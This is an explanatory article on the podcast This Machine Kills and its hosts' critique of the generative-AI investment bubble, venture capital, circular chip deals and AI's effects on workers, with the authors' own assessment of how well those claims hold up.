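# This Machine Kills on AI hype, venture capital and the generative AI bubble

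## What is This Machine Kills, and how does it explain technology?

This Machine Kills is a podcast about technology and political economy, the study of how ownership, money and political power shape what a society produces and who gains from it. Jathan Sadowski, an academic in Melbourne, and Edward Ongweso Jr., a journalist in Brooklyn, host the show, and Jereme Brown handles production and music. They describe it as "agitprop against innovation and capital". Agitprop is a Soviet-era word for political propaganda in popular form, and the hosts don't claim to be neutral. By 2026 much of their output was about generative AI, software that produces text, images or computer code on request, and the data centers and power plants behind it. They see the boom mainly as a way for investors and large technology companies to increase their capital.

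The hosts were making the same sort of argument about other companies years earlier. The first episode, released on 8 August 2020, dealt with the ties between technology firms and police departments. According to the show notes, the hosts went through Uber's earnings reports in episode 3 and analysed Palantir's S-1 in episode 5. Palantir sells data-analysis software to governments, and an S-1 is the filing an American company makes before it sells shares to the public. An episode on SoftBank, the Japanese investment group, followed two weeks later. These episodes came out more than two years before ChatGPT, so the hosts did not develop their critique in response to the AI boom, but they also came to the boom with their judgment partly formed.

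Kevin Crane, who reviewed Sadowski's latest book for the socialist site Counterfire, complains that the socialist left was late to criticize the tech sector and had little to show before the Covid-19 pandemic. This Machine Kills started in August 2020, which fits his timeline.

The hosts release about one episode a week, alternating between free episodes and episodes for paying subscribers on Patreon. Free episodes run for over an hour, and non-subscribers can hear a few minutes of each paid episode as a preview. The first subscriber episode, number 13, came out in October 2020. In it, the two hosts discussed how they came to their politics. The public feed held 483 items in early June 2026 and 494 by late August. The latest episode listed there, number 471, is dated 22 August 2026 and covers the New York police's surveillance systems.

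Most guests are researchers, journalists or organizers on the hosts' side of the argument. Veena Dubal, a law professor, discussed gig work in 2020. Aaron Benanav, who wrote *Automation and the Future of Work*, appeared that autumn and returned for two episodes on what might replace capitalism. In January 2026, two members of the National Union of Healthcare Workers described their contract dispute with the hospital group Kaiser Permanente over AI in mental health care. Exceptions include the security technologist Bruce Schneier, who spent part of an episode in February 2026 explaining how AI can strengthen democracy.

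This Machine Kills had 878 subscribers and 53,861 plays on Castbox in April 2026. Its total audience is hard to estimate because Castbox is one of many podcast apps, and the share of listeners who use it is unknown.

### The two hosts

Sadowski is a senior lecturer in the Faculty of Information Technology at Monash University. In *The Dangerous Combination of Technology and Capitalism*, a Tech Policy Press interview (Hendrix, 2025), he explains his work through his background. He was born on the Gulf Coast of Mississippi, went to high school in South Dakota, and was the first in his family to go to college. His father was a shipyard electrician and his stepfather a carpenter and mason. A science teacher who also ranched cattle taught him to weld during lunch hours. Sadowski says he grew up among people who routinely took machines apart, and he thinks technology companies have deliberately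 taken that habit away from everyone else.

Sadowski's academic research is on "smart" technology and the companies that sell it. In his first book, *Too Smart*, he gives the example of Amazon's shop without a checkout, where customers save a few minutes while hundreds of small cameras record where they linger and what they put back on the shelf. He quotes the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who said in 2017 that big firms sometimes release a product "not for the revenue, but for the data". The podcast also draws on his research. Episode 16 grew out of two of his papers on how technology firms move from overseeing a city's government to running its services and then to owning its space. The notes for a July 2026 episode link to his new paper on the machine-learning value chain.

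Ongweso writes about technology, finance and labor, and used to be a staff writer at Motherboard, Vice's technology desk, according to *Edward Ongweso, Jr*, a short guest biography on the site of This Is Hell!, another interview program. He now publishes a newsletter, *The Tech Bubble*, where he wrote about ride-hailing apps, the value of DNA data and Saudi Arabia's ambitions between April and September 2025. On 8 September he published an essay on the "Silicon Valley Consensus", his name for the coalition that he says drives the AI build-out. He reports from the Consumer Electronics Show in Las Vegas every year. In August 2026 the hosts discussed his work with communities in Tulsa that were fighting data center development.

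### The method

Sadowski's *The Mechanic and the Luddite* (University of California Press, 2025) is the fullest written account of how the hosts think. Crane describes the book as based on the podcast, though Sadowski is the only one of the two hosts who wrote it. After two opening chapters, it covers innovation, data, labor, landlords, risk and futures. The mechanic of the title knows how a machine works and how to repair it. The Luddite, named after the English workers who broke textile machinery in the 1810s, knows "why the machine was built, whose purposes it serves" and when people should take it apart.

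Sadowski told Hendrix that many critical books about technology give readers conclusions, such as why biased software is bad. He wanted to teach the reasoning so that readers could reach their own conclusions about the next product. The reasoning is Marxist, meaning it starts from who owns the means of production and who has to work for the owners, and treats a new technology as a product of that arrangement.

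Episode 4 shows how the podcast's approach differs from other criticism of the industry. Shoshana Zuboff's *The Age of Surveillance Capitalism*, probably the best-known book in the field at the time, presents the harvesting of personal data as a departure from normal capitalism. The hosts called that a reactionary critique. In their view, ordinary capitalism leads to surveillance once the tools are available, and blaming a "rogue mutation" excuses capitalism itself.

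In practice the method comes down to a handful of questions, though the hosts use them as a habit more than a checklist.

They ask who pays for technology. Companies divide their spending into capital expenditure, or capex, which buys long-lived assets such as data centers and chips, and operating expenditure, or opex, which covers running costs, including most wages. They spend capex first and have to earn it back over years, so someone has to believe in the future income before it exists. For young technology companies, that is often a venture capital fund, which buys shares in many start-ups and counts on a few enormous gains.

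They ask who owns a technology, because the owner decides what it is for. The key idea is capital accumulation, which means investing money to make more money, then investing that too. An owner under this pressure needs a return, and a product's usefulness to other people is a means to it. Ng's remark about launching products for the data fits this pattern. *Jathan Sadowski, The Mechanic and the Luddite*, Forelle's (2026) review for the *International Journal of Communication*, reports Sadowski's argument that data is itself a form of capital, which is why companies accumulate it even when they admit they have no use for it yet.

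Then they ask whose costs the technology cuts and whom it harms. An employer most obviously saves on wages. The harm can fall on people who don't appear in the company's accounts, such as the neighbors of a power plant.

The hosts tend to discuss what a technology can do last, and with suspicion. They expect hype, meaning claims that go beyond the evidence and help attract money, customers or political support. Enough hype can feed a bubble, in which asset prices and investment rise well beyond what later earnings can justify. The hosts also think critics spread hype when they treat a salesman's fantasy as the thing to fear. Their notes for an October 2020 episode on Neuralink, Elon Musk's brain-implant company, quote their guest Danielle Carr, who worried about "something much more disappointing," a future that is a more intense version of the present.

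The hosts follow this order in practice, but the book doesn't fully support it. Sadowski calls the mechanic and the Luddite two sides of the same coin, and the mechanic's job is to find out what a machine really does. But when the hosts open with Uber's earnings or Palantir's share filing, they start with the money.

### Landlords and tractors

The chapter on landlords applies the method to technology unrelated to generative AI. Rent here means income from controlling access to something rather than making it. As Forelle summarizes the chapter, Silicon Valley companies claim to lead in creating value but profit by capturing it. They sell subscriptions where they could have sold products, write onerous terms of service, and practice "digital enclosure", which roughly means using digital tools to control access to something people want to use. Sadowski insists that these are the old landlords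 with new tools and more confidence, not a new class of owner.

In the interview with Hendrix, Sadowski gave an example that fits the chapter, the John Deere tractor. Farmers depend on it for a living, and many have the skill to repair it. The company stops them with software locks and legal restrictions, and the Federal Trade Commission, the US agency for consumer protection and competition, had just sued over it. The farmer pays for the tractor and owns it on paper, but the company controls who may open it up. Locks of this kind save nobody money. Presumably they protect the company's income from authorized repairs, which makes that income rent. The harm falls on the farmer with a broken machine. Sadowski never suggests that the tractor can't do a tractor's work.

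So the hosts can use this method to condemn a machine that works perfectly well. When they also say that an AI product doesn't work, they are making a separate claim that needs its own evidence.

The chapter on risk mixes the two. Sadowski had already written about insurance in *Draining the Risk Pool*, a Real Life essay on how insurers use networked devices and algorithms to watch and price their customers. According to Forelle, he argues in the book that society has moved from sharing risks to making each person carry their own, and that this traps people who are already badly off. He also argues that the models used to score people look neutral but are biased and incomplete. Better models could fix the bias and the gaps, but they wouldn't restore risk sharing and might reduce it further, since an insurer that could predict each customer's losses exactly would have no reason to pool them.

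Forelle recommends the book but says that Sadowski generalizes broadly and rarely examines how a technology plays out in a particular place. She also says he stays close to Marxist theory without discussing its weaknesses, and makes little use of feminist, decolonial or disability scholarship. The criticism about theory matters most to anyone testing the show's claims, because if every technology built under capitalism expresses capitalism, no example can count against the view. The method can still be tested because its questions are mostly factual. Accounts, contracts and court filings show who paid and who gained, and this evidence can prove the hosts wrong.

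### What a reader can check

Anyone can read the show notes, which usually consist of a paragraph on the episode's argument and a list of links. For about half of the recent episodes, non-subscribers get only these notes and a short preview. Between mid-December 2025 and early June 2026, This Machine Kills released thirteen previews of subscriber episodes, each 4 to 9 minutes long. Together they last 87 minutes, about as long as one ordinary free episode.

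Transcripts of This Machine Kills are scarce, and the hosts do not appear to publish any. The podcast app Metacast advertises one for the *Patreon Preview* of episode 202, not the full episode. StationLM, a service that publishes AI analyses of podcasts, listed 440 episodes in June 2026 and had analyzed four of them.

Much of what outsiders can say about the hosts' positions therefore rests on the notes, which convey an episode's main argument reliably but its qualifications and asides poorly. The links need particular care. In April 2026, the notes for episode 455 linked to an article in the socialist magazine *Jacobin* titled "Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution". A reader who saw only the link might take it for a recommendation, but the hosts had spent the episode attacking left-wing arguments against a moratorium on data centers.

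## Why do the hosts call the AI boom a bubble?

The hosts' argument starts with venture capital. Funds need a few of their companies to become enormous, and Ongweso argues that this affects which technologies get built and what their makers promise.

### How a venture fund makes money

A hypothetical fund raises $100 million and puts $5 million into each of 20 start-ups, for a tenth of each company. Fifteen fail, and four return what the fund put in, $20 million in all. If the fund's own investors expect to triple their money, the last company has to bring in $280 million, which means it must be worth $2.8 billion when the fund sells its tenth. A solid business worth $100 million would bring in only $10 million and barely change the result. Investors call this dependence on a few big winners the power law. The Ink's *How Venture Capital Broke America* explains that it leads funds to set every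 start-up a huge target, since most will fail and the few winners have to make up for the rest.

Venture capital funds need a start-up's valuation to rise soon, even if its profits come later. Suppose new investors value the last start-up at $500 million after two years. The fund's $5 million stake is then worth $50 million on paper, even if the company has lost money every month, and the managers can point to that gain when they raise their next fund. They typically keep a fifth of the final profit (here $40 million) and charge a yearly fee whatever happens. The fund gets its cash at the "exit", when it sells its shares to another company or to the public.

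A venture capital fund gains when other investors believe in a start-up's future, and hype encourages that belief. Jacobin's *Don't Believe the Hype — or Doom — About AI* (2025) quotes Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, as saying that "the venture capital business model needs to be understood as requiring hype". Ongweso made a similar argument in *Abolish Venture Capital*, a 2023 interview on the podcast Tech Won't Save Us about why venture-funded technologies, most recently AI, fall short of their marketing.

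In *The Plot Against Finance* (Boston Review, 2024), Ongweso adds that high valuations give start-ups money to attack competitors and pressure governments. He traces venture capital's growth to a 1979 rule change that let American pension funds invest more in it. The industry grew from $100–200 million in the 1970s to $4 billion by the end of the 1980s. He wants to shut pension money out again, tax paper gains aggressively and set up a public investment authority. His essay *Abolish Venture Capitalism* (The Nation, 2023) includes a reply from the *New York Times* columnist Farhad Manjoo, who agreed with some of the criticism but thought venture capital necessary and fixable.

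### The Uber precedent

Uber was the hosts' favorite example long before the AI boom. It sold rides below cost, using investors' money to cover the difference, and ignored or fought taxi rules until cities changed them. Ongweso was still writing about Uber when he turned to AI infrastructure. He published the first part of "Uber's Bastards", on the spread of the ride-hailing model, in January 2025 and the second in late March. His first Silicon Valley Consensus essay came out between the two.

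American Affairs' *Understanding the LLM Bubble* (2026) compares the AI boom with Uber in full. It acknowledges that rides and data centers have little in common economically, but bases the comparison on the investors, who in both cases wanted huge profits from selling shares to the public without having found a viable business. In its first fourteen years, Uber lost $33 billion and showed no path to profit.

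But Uber reported its first annual operating profit for 2023 and is still in business. Changing Lanes' *Whatever Happened to the Uber Bezzle?* splits the critics' case into four claims: Uber's fares depended on subsidy, its costs depended on gaps in regulation, competition would rule out profit, and the company would collapse once the subsidies ended. The first two fitted the facts well through 2022, but the other two proved wrong.

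Ongweso's version holds up against this better than most. In the *Boston Review* essay, he says that Uber, Lyft and Airbnb turned misallocated capital into political power, then used that power to reshape markets so that they could last after the easy money had gone. He would therefore expect Uber to become profitable. In *Ride-sharing apps are bad, actually* (2025), he defends his criticism against the commentator Matthew Yglesias, who had credited Uber with breaking up taxi cartels, reducing drunk driving and reducing racial discrimination in pickups. Uber's profits can't settle their disagreement over whether the company did any good.

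The precedent weakens the case that AI companies will fail because they lose money, since it shows that a company can burn through $33 billion and survive.

### The Silicon Valley Consensus

Venture capital is funding a smaller share of AI than it did of Uber. Ongweso noted in *Boston Review* that Microsoft, Alphabet and Amazon outspent venture funds two to one on AI start-ups in 2023. His theory of the boom therefore had to include investors besides venture capitalists.

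The March 2025 essay covered the overbuilding of AI infrastructure and its energy supply. The second, The Tech Bubble's *The Silicon Valley Consensus & the "AI Economy"*, followed in September and named the coalition's members as hyperscalers (companies such as Microsoft and Amazon that run very large data centers and rent out computing), venture capitalists, fossil fuel firms, conservatives and reactionaries. Ongweso accuses the coalition of "overbuilding, overvaluing, and overinvesting" in computing infrastructure. He thinks the "AI economy" has less to do with productivity than with installing a new political and economic order.

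Ongweso's *Boston Review* essay explains what most of them get out of it. Venture capitalists get higher valuations and exits. Fossil fuel companies get new customers for coal and gas power, along with cloud and AI services that help them produce more. Asset managers such as BlackRock and Blackstone get a stream of deals to profit from. The large technology companies get to expand their infrastructure. What the politicians get is less clear, though Ongweso says President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires set off an outpouring of industry support for Trump.

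Most of these people collect their money before anyone knows whether AI will be profitable. A chipmaker earns its revenue on delivery, an asset manager charges fees on the deal, and a venture fund can sell its shares in a public offering. All three could still have done well if half the data centers turned out to be useless in 2030. So Ongweso's claim that overbuilding can suit the coalition is quite plausible for the suppliers and middlemen.

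Ongweso's explanation is much less plausible for the hyperscalers, which own the data centers. *Too Big to Fail*, a critical report from the AI Now Institute, a research group whose directors have been guests on the show, says that Microsoft, Google and Meta need AI to be profitable because they have funded so much of the boom. *The Game Theory of AI CapEx*, from Sequoia Capital, a venture firm with money in AI, offers a simpler explanation for why they would overbuild. A company alone in the market would wait for revenue and improve its designs before building more, but a company with rivals commits to years of spending early because it fears being left behind. This doesn't require a coalition. The two explanations are compatible, but most of the spending would look the same under either, so the spending on its own can't prove Ongweso's.

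Government support is better evidence for a coalition, because companies have to ask for it. In episode 443, from February 2026, Brian Chen of the research institute Data & Society discussed his report on what he calls the Big AI State. The episode notes list three kinds of intervention by the Trump administration: reducing the risk of building data centers and power supplies, pushing American AI into foreign markets, and taking shares in private companies along the supply chain. Chen and the hosts also discussed how a different government should use the same tools, so they don't object to industrial policy itself.

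The Climate and Community Institute's *AI First* adds weak antitrust enforcement and government purchasing, especially for the military and surveillance, to the list. It argues that officials have come to see AI as "too strategic to fail". OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, encouraged that suspicion in late 2025 when she suggested that the company's spending might need a government loan guarantee, as the Institute for New Economic Thinking's *The U.S. Is Betting the Economy on Scaling AI* recounts. She soon said that OpenAI wasn't seeking one.

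### How a circular deal works

In a circular deal, a supplier invests in a customer that spends the money on the supplier's products. Suppose a chipmaker buys $10 billion of shares in an AI company, which spends the full $10 billion on chips that cost the chipmaker $4 billion to make. Later, new investors pay twice as much per share as the chipmaker did.

| Step (billions of dollars) | Supplier's revenue | Supplier's cash | Value of its shares |
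|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier buys shares | 0 | −10 | +10 |
| Customer buys chips | +10 | +6 | 0 |
| New investors double the share price | 0 | 0 | +10 |
| Total | 10 | −4 | 20 |

The supplier reports $10 billion of sales and $6 billion of profit on them, and then perhaps another $10 billion of gains on its shares in the AI company, but it has $4 billion less cash than when it started. The same sale to an ordinary customer would have brought in $6 billion of cash after costs. If the AI company fails, the shares are worth nothing and the supplier has in effect given away chips that cost it $4 billion. But if the AI company finds paying customers, this was a good investment, and manufacturers have long lent money to buyers for similar reasons.

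Much of the apparently separate demand for AI computing depends on whether OpenAI can pay its bills. Chicago Policy Review's *The Fragile Foundations of the AI Economy* reports that Nvidia both supplies chips to CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing, and is a major investor in it. As much as 70 percent of CoreWeave's revenue comes from Microsoft, and CoreWeave owes $34 billion in lease payments through 2028. Microsoft in turn has built much of its capacity for OpenAI. A Microsoft executive testified that the OpenAI relationship had cost "over $100 billion", including a $13 billion investment, according to *The AI Demand Bubble* in the critic's newsletter Where's Your Ed At.

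The gains on shareholdings are now large enough to distort earnings across the stock market. According to an analysis quoted on DSHR's Blog (2026), Alphabet, Amazon and Nvidia reported $69.2 billion in non-operating income for the first quarter of 2026, much of it unrealized gains on shares that are hard to sell. This income raised the S&P 500's total earnings for the quarter by about 12%.

Circular money can't explain all of Nvidia's sales. Its data center revenue was $75.2 billion in a single quarter, up 92% in a year, according to theCUBE Research, and the richest technology companies are paying for a large part of that from their own profits. The same analysts warn that almost every chip gets used while chips are scarce, so full data centers today don't show what will happen once supply catches up.

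It is hard to tell what the hosts themselves say about Nvidia, Microsoft and OpenAI. The show notes from July 2025 to early June 2026 mention Nvidia only in the headline of a Bloomberg article on circular deals, linked under episode 428, whose description is about a new bank and Peter Thiel's lectures on the Antichrist. The notes don't mention Microsoft, but they mention OpenAI repeatedly, and one full episode is about its industrial policy proposals. Ongweso is blunter in his newsletter, where a September 2025 headline refers to "OpenAI's addiction to wasting capital".

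### Do the customers gain anything?

Investors eventually have to recover all this money from people who pay to use AI. In episode 426, from October 2025, the hosts discussed a *Financial Times* report that America's largest companies keep talking about AI but can't explain its benefits. According to the episode notes, nearly every company is excited about AI, but "none of them" can work out how it is beneficial or profitable.

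The hosts were wrong to say "none". In *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026), the consultancy McKinsey found that 37% of companies in its survey reported some effect of AI on operating profit. But the hosts were right about most companies, and the share reporting an effect had not risen since the previous survey, even though models had become much better over the year. Even a tiny saving in customer service could also count as "some effect".

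The hosts also argued in episode 426 that AI companies can't find a profitable use for AI either, so they fall back on surveillance and targeted advertising. Their example was Meta's plan to use people's conversations with its AI to target ads. This is weak evidence of failure, because advertising was already Meta's business and was very profitable. If chatbots can sell ads as well as search engines do, investors may get their money back through the same surveillance of users that the hosts object to.

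In episode 430, the hosts argue that Amazon and Meta laid people off to keep paying for AI infrastructure. In episode 438, at the end of 2025, they discussed what might become of the "big beautiful bubble of overinflated assets, overinvested infrastructure, and overhyped technology". The notes for the seven-minute free preview don't give a date for a crash. Ongweso had already warned against expecting one soon, and two years later his forecast had held up better than those of many critics. He wrote in *Boston Review* that people had been waiting for the tech bubble to burst for well over a decade, and that the slump of 2022 had proved illusory.

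### The numbers in late 2026

OpenAI took in $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost three times as much as a year earlier, but made an adjusted operating loss of $10.9 billion, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (November 2026). It spent about $2.09 for every dollar it earned. Three quarters of losses at that rate would equal Uber's total losses over fourteen years.

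Growth may also have slowed. Citing *The Wall Street Journal*, Fortune reported in *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating...* (December 2026) that OpenAI's annualized revenue (recent sales scaled up to a year) was about $50 billion at the end of November and had hardly changed in two months. OpenAI says it is growing rapidly. A widely reported September figure of $70 billion had counted sales through partners in full, as Axios explained in *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (October 2026). Anthropic also counts its sales that way, so the two companies' revenue figures may not be directly comparable.

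Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned up to about $740 billion of capital expenditure for 2026, according to the sum of the figures in Fortune's *Fears over $828 billion AI capex spending spree...* (October 2026). They spent about $410 billion in 2025. In mid-2026, Dubach's *AI Capex Arms Race* cited a projection that Alphabet's free cash flow, the money left after running costs and investment, would fall by roughly 90% that year. The Next Web reported in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion to the AI build-out* that free cash flow at both Alphabet and Meta had turned negative by October.

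Martin Casado of the venture firm Andreessen Horowitz (a16z) had argued in February that a fall in share prices needn't become a systemic collapse. In a16z's *Why This Isn't the Dot-Com Bubble* (2026), he contrasted WorldCom, the telecom company that collapsed in 2002 with $40 billion of debt, with today's technology giants, which have hundreds of billions of dollars on their balance sheets. His firm invests in AI, but the distinction is sound, and a company like Alphabet can survive a very expensive mistake.

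It has less force now that the builders are borrowing heavily. Reuters reported in *Bank of England sees growing financial risks as AI borrowing surges* (November 2026) that the largest cloud companies were on track to issue over $300 billion of bonds that year. The Bank called AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque" and warned that this could spread stress through the financial system. The Bank does not write agitprop, but its description is close to the hosts' own. IEEE ComSoc's *Huge Risks for the proposed $500B AI Investments* (2026), a blog post researched with an AI tool, describes a plan by six Wall Street firms to raise $500 billion for Nvidia's customers, many of whom had struggled to get ordinary credit.

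### Unprofitable now, or unprofitable for good?

None of this proves that AI companies can't become profitable. In late 2025, Stratechery's *The Benefits of Bubbles* compared OpenAI's reported revenue of about $13 billion with $1.4 trillion of infrastructure deals. A year later, OpenAI's annualized revenue was nearly four times that $13 billion. Costs are falling too. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the price of reaching a given benchmark score drops about 13-fold a year, so a task that was too expensive to automate in 2025 may be cheap to automate in 2027.

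Whether revenue growth makes OpenAI profitable depends on how fast its total costs grow. If its quarterly revenue tripled again to $30 billion while its costs doubled, it would still lose almost $12 billion. If costs rose by 40%, it would roughly break even. Falling prices help only up to a point, because competitors' prices also fall and customers keep asking for the newest, most expensive models.

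They also hurt whoever owns the older chips. Dubach points out that cheaper AI can increase demand while shortening the time in which hardware earns a decent return. This may not show up in the accounts for a while. A company that buys $6 billion of servers and expects them to last six years records a cost of $1 billion a year. If they are obsolete after three, the true cost was $2 billion a year and the early profits were overstated. Analysts disagree about how large the gap is between recorded and true costs.

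The consultancy Bain estimated that the AI build-out needs $2 trillion in yearly revenue by 2030 to pay off. The AI Now Institute's *The Problem of Data Centers* cites this figure against the industry. OpenAI's current sales are 2.5% of that amount. AI could become a profitable business at a quarter of Bain's figure and still ruin many of the people who financed it.

Defenders of the boom often accept that it is a bubble. Stratechery calls it one and argues that bubbles can be useful. Duke Deep Tech's *Caution and Opportunity* recounts that the NASDAQ index fell 76% in the dot-com crash, but the boom left behind more than 80 million miles of fiber-optic cable and much cheaper internet access. Even Doctorow (2023), who saw AI as a bubble full of fraud, allowed in *What Kind of Bubble is AI?* that it might leave something valuable, as the fiber boom did and Uber, in his view, did not. However,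 AI chips age within years, while fiber stays useful for decades. The power lines and buildings would last longer than the chips, as would the trained models and the methods for making them.

The hosts can grant that AI is useful and still call it a bubble, because they are asking who loses money when prices fall. In episode 460, from June 2026, they returned to the venture fund's exit. Anthropic was filing to sell shares to the public, and OpenAI and SpaceX were expected to follow. The hosts discussed what the episode notes call $3–4 trillion of "liquidity events", meaning chances for shareholders to turn shares into cash. That figure is presumably the companies' combined value, and a first offering usually sells only a small part of it. But once the shares trade, early investors can gradually sell the rest to pension funds and ordinary savers, who will then own the companies when the servers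 have to be replaced.

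## What do they say AI does to workers, and what do they want done?

The AI boom may cost pension savers money later, and the hosts of This Machine Kills think employees at the technology companies are already losing their jobs because of it. In episode 430, from November 2025, they discussed the layoffs at Amazon and Meta and argued that AI capex was "driving the gutting of opex in the form of labor costs", meaning that the companies were cutting payroll because they were buying chips.

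### Paying for chips with wages

Executives often say instead that AI now does the work of the people who were laid off. In the hosts' view, the software may do nothing useful, and the remaining staff either pick up the work or leave it undone. So the hosts can blame AI for layoffs without believing that it works.

*A Luddite's Guide to the AI Economy* (Bateman and Merchant, 2026) also discusses "AI washing", in which a company blames AI for layoffs it wanted to make anyway. Brian Merchant, a journalist who wrote a history of the Luddites, credits the phrase to Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive.

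The notes for episode 430 link to a Reuters report that Amazon was targeting as many as 30,000 corporate jobs for cuts. If each job costs $200,000 a year in salary, shares and benefits, which is a rough but plausible guess, the cuts would save $6 billion a year. That is about 5% of the roughly $125 billion in capital spending that Amazon had told investors to expect in 2025. At $400,000 a job, the savings would cover just under 10%. To cover all of it at $200,000 a job, Amazon would have to cut 625,000 jobs. Some of the $125 billion also went on warehouses and other things unrelated to AI.

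So the layoffs didn't pay for the data centers in any literal sense.

The hosts' argument is stronger when applied to reported profit, which a wage cut raises almost immediately. If Amazon spread the $125 billion over six years, it would record a cost of about $21 billion a year, and $6 billion of savings would offset more than a quarter of that. But another year of heavy spending would raise the annual cost, so Amazon would have to keep cutting to get the same effect.

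Amazon may also have wanted to reassure shareholders. The hosts linked to a *Financial Times* article about how the AI spending was testing investors' patience, and a large round of layoffs is a quick way to look careful with money. This seems to me the most plausible version of the claim, but it is hard to tell apart from ordinary cost-cutting. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, told investors that the cuts weren't really about money or, at that point, AI. He blamed the company's culture and the layers of staff it had added while growing fast. Companies that also hired too many people during the pandemic but aren't building data centers would offer a test of his explanation against the hosts'. If those companies cut just as deeply, spending on data centers doesn't explain much about Amazon's layoffs.

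Meta is a worse example. According to the CNBC headline in the episode notes, it laid off 600 people from its own "bloated" AI unit while a new boss consolidated control. Even if each job cost $500,000 a year, the layoffs would save only $300 million a year. A company cutting staff to pay for AI would be unlikely to start with the people building it, and an internal reorganization explains the cuts at least as well.

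### More work for the people who stay

In episode 449 of This Machine Kills, in March 2026, the hosts discussed two studies that they said showed AI intensifying and expanding work instead of lightening it. They declared their thinking "validated yet again".

The first is by Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye of the University of California, Berkeley, who described their early results in Harvard Business Review's *AI doesn't reduce work—it intensifies it* (2026). They followed an American technology company with about 200 employees from April to December 2025. Isarta's *Does AI Reduce Work… or Increase Pressure?* adds that they observed staff on site two days a week and did about 40 interviews with engineers, designers and others.

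Employees worked faster, took on a wider range of tasks and worked during more hours of the day. Some wrote code by hand while AI produced another version, or ran several AI agents at once. Others revived long-postponed tasks because AI could handle them in the background. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) recognized the pattern. In *AI Doesn't Reduce Work—It Intensifies It*, he calls the productivity boost in his own work "exhausting".

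The episode notes call both studies "big", which overstates this one. Ranganathan and Ye studied a single company, with no similar company without AI to compare it to. They could watch how people's habits changed, much of which a survey would probably have missed, but they can't say how common the effect is or whether it lasts after the novelty wears off. The *Wall Street Journal* covered the second study under the headline "AI Isn't Lightening Workloads. It's Making Them More Intense", so that study's findings at least point the same way.

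One detail from the Berkeley study is awkward for the hosts. The company paid for AI subscriptions but never ordered anyone to use them, and workers did more partly because they found it rewarding. A Marxist can answer that the owner gains either way, and that a worker who enjoys the job more may still have made a bad bargain. If someone produces 20% more by working 10% longer for the same salary, the labor cost of each unit falls by about 17% and the worker's hourly pay falls by about 9%.

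Intensification doesn't rule out job losses, either. Four people who each do a quarter more work can replace a team of five.

### Is AI taking jobs?

By August 2026, employers had cited AI in nearly 10% of the year's layoff plans, according to a study that Alex Hanna mentions in Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000's *Working 9 to Hype* (2026). Hanna and her co-host, Emily Bender, who are as skeptical of AI as the hosts of This Machine Kills, argue that companies often hire the same workers back for lower pay and fewer benefits. Because the 10% figure relies on the reasons employers give, it may include a good deal of AI washing (blaming AI for layoffs made for other reasons) and miss companies that replace people quietly.

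Merchant has collected stories from hundreds of workers who say AI harmed their jobs. He told Bateman that illustrators, copywriters and translators lost work soon after the AI boom began. Many illustrators used to pay the rent with pictures for internal presentations and company magazines, where a client will accept something 60 or 70% as good. Translators increasingly check a machine's output, and employers use that as a reason to pay them less. Merchant admits that his sample is partly self-selected, since he asks people to write in about how AI killed their job. We can't use it to estimate how many jobs have gone, but it shows how skilled people can lose paid work to a mediocre product.

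The hosts have a harder time dismissing AI as a reason for job cuts in software. Even Merchant says there is little dispute that AI can write code, though he adds that people still have to check it. It is therefore at least plausible when a software company says it needs fewer programmers because of AI. But the company doesn't have to cut jobs, since it could also keep its programmers and build more.

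None of this shows how much AI has changed employment as a whole. Merchant thinks in ten years it could be central to the average corporate office or fairly peripheral. Even if it is peripheral, it could gut a few occupations.

### Therapists at Kaiser

In episode 441, two union members discussed their dispute with Kaiser Permanente and said the hospital group wanted to keep the option of using AI more deeply in mental health care and replacing staff with it. The episode notes link to a KQED article headlined "Will AI Replace Your Therapist? Kaiser Won't Say No".

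This is the union's account. Kaiser may have refused to rule out replacing therapists because it plans to, or only because it doesn't want to commit itself before it knows what the software can do. The difference matters little to therapists. Once a clinic has redesigned its work around software, a union has much less to bargain with, so it makes sense to ask for a promise early. The therapists need Kaiser to agree in writing not to replace them with a chatbot, which doesn't require proving whether a chatbot can do their job.

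A promise like that could also hurt patients. If an AI tool turned out to help people who are waiting months for a therapist, a strict ban would protect jobs but deny those people that help. A contract could deal with this by allowing tools that assist therapists while forbidding the hospital to reduce the number of therapists, but the two sides would still have to agree on what counts as assisting.

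The hosts also worry about tools that keep staff in place but take away their judgment. In This Machine Kills episode 450, they attacked an Australian algorithm that decides how much home care old people get. They said it turned human experts into "vestigial organs". About 800 people had applied for a review of its decisions.

### What the hosts mean by Luddism

The hosts use Luddism to mean opposition to technology that serves owners at the expense of workers and communities. They take the idea from the original Luddites, whose history Merchant recounts. English stocking-makers took pride in knitting a stocking in one piece. The wide frame let a less skilled worker make pieces of cloth quickly and stitch them together, but the seam soon fell apart. Merchant says the machine was no great technical advance. Factory owners used it to undercut craftsmen, and ignored laws that required seven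 years of apprenticeship and set standards of quality. The craftsmen already used machines at home and often modified them. They objected above all to working ten-hour days in somebody else's factory.

His story leaves out the people who bought the stockings. Some of them presumably wanted a cheap pair, even one that wore out sooner, and the hosts' definition doesn't obviously account for them.

For the hosts, Luddism means going after the companies that make a technology, not disliking gadgets or banning people from using them. In December 2025 they criticized restrictions on vaping, pornography and teenagers' social media for putting the burden on users and leaving producers alone. In November 2025 they spoke with members of Amazon Employees for Climate Justice, who were organizing inside Amazon over its AI roll-out and data centers.

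### Should the left try to stop data centers?

In March 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez announced a bill to halt construction of new AI data centers across the United States. The conditions for lifting the pause include protections for privacy, electricity prices and the environment, and a share of the economic gains for workers, according to ZNetwork's *Is the AI Industry Reformable?* Maine's legislature passed a statewide pause, but the governor vetoed it. By the summer, at least 100 local governments had approved moratoriums, according to *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* from Brookings, a Washington research institute.

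Holly Buck, who teaches environment and sustainability at the University at Buffalo, made the left-wing case against all this in *Democratic Governance of AI Is the Real Solution* (Jacobin, 2026). She accepts that AI could do serious harm and wants democratic control over it. But she thinks a moratorium applies "not in my backyard" tactics, such as tying projects up in red tape, to problems that need a different answer. She also thinks it could increase the concentration of wealth that its supporters want to stop.

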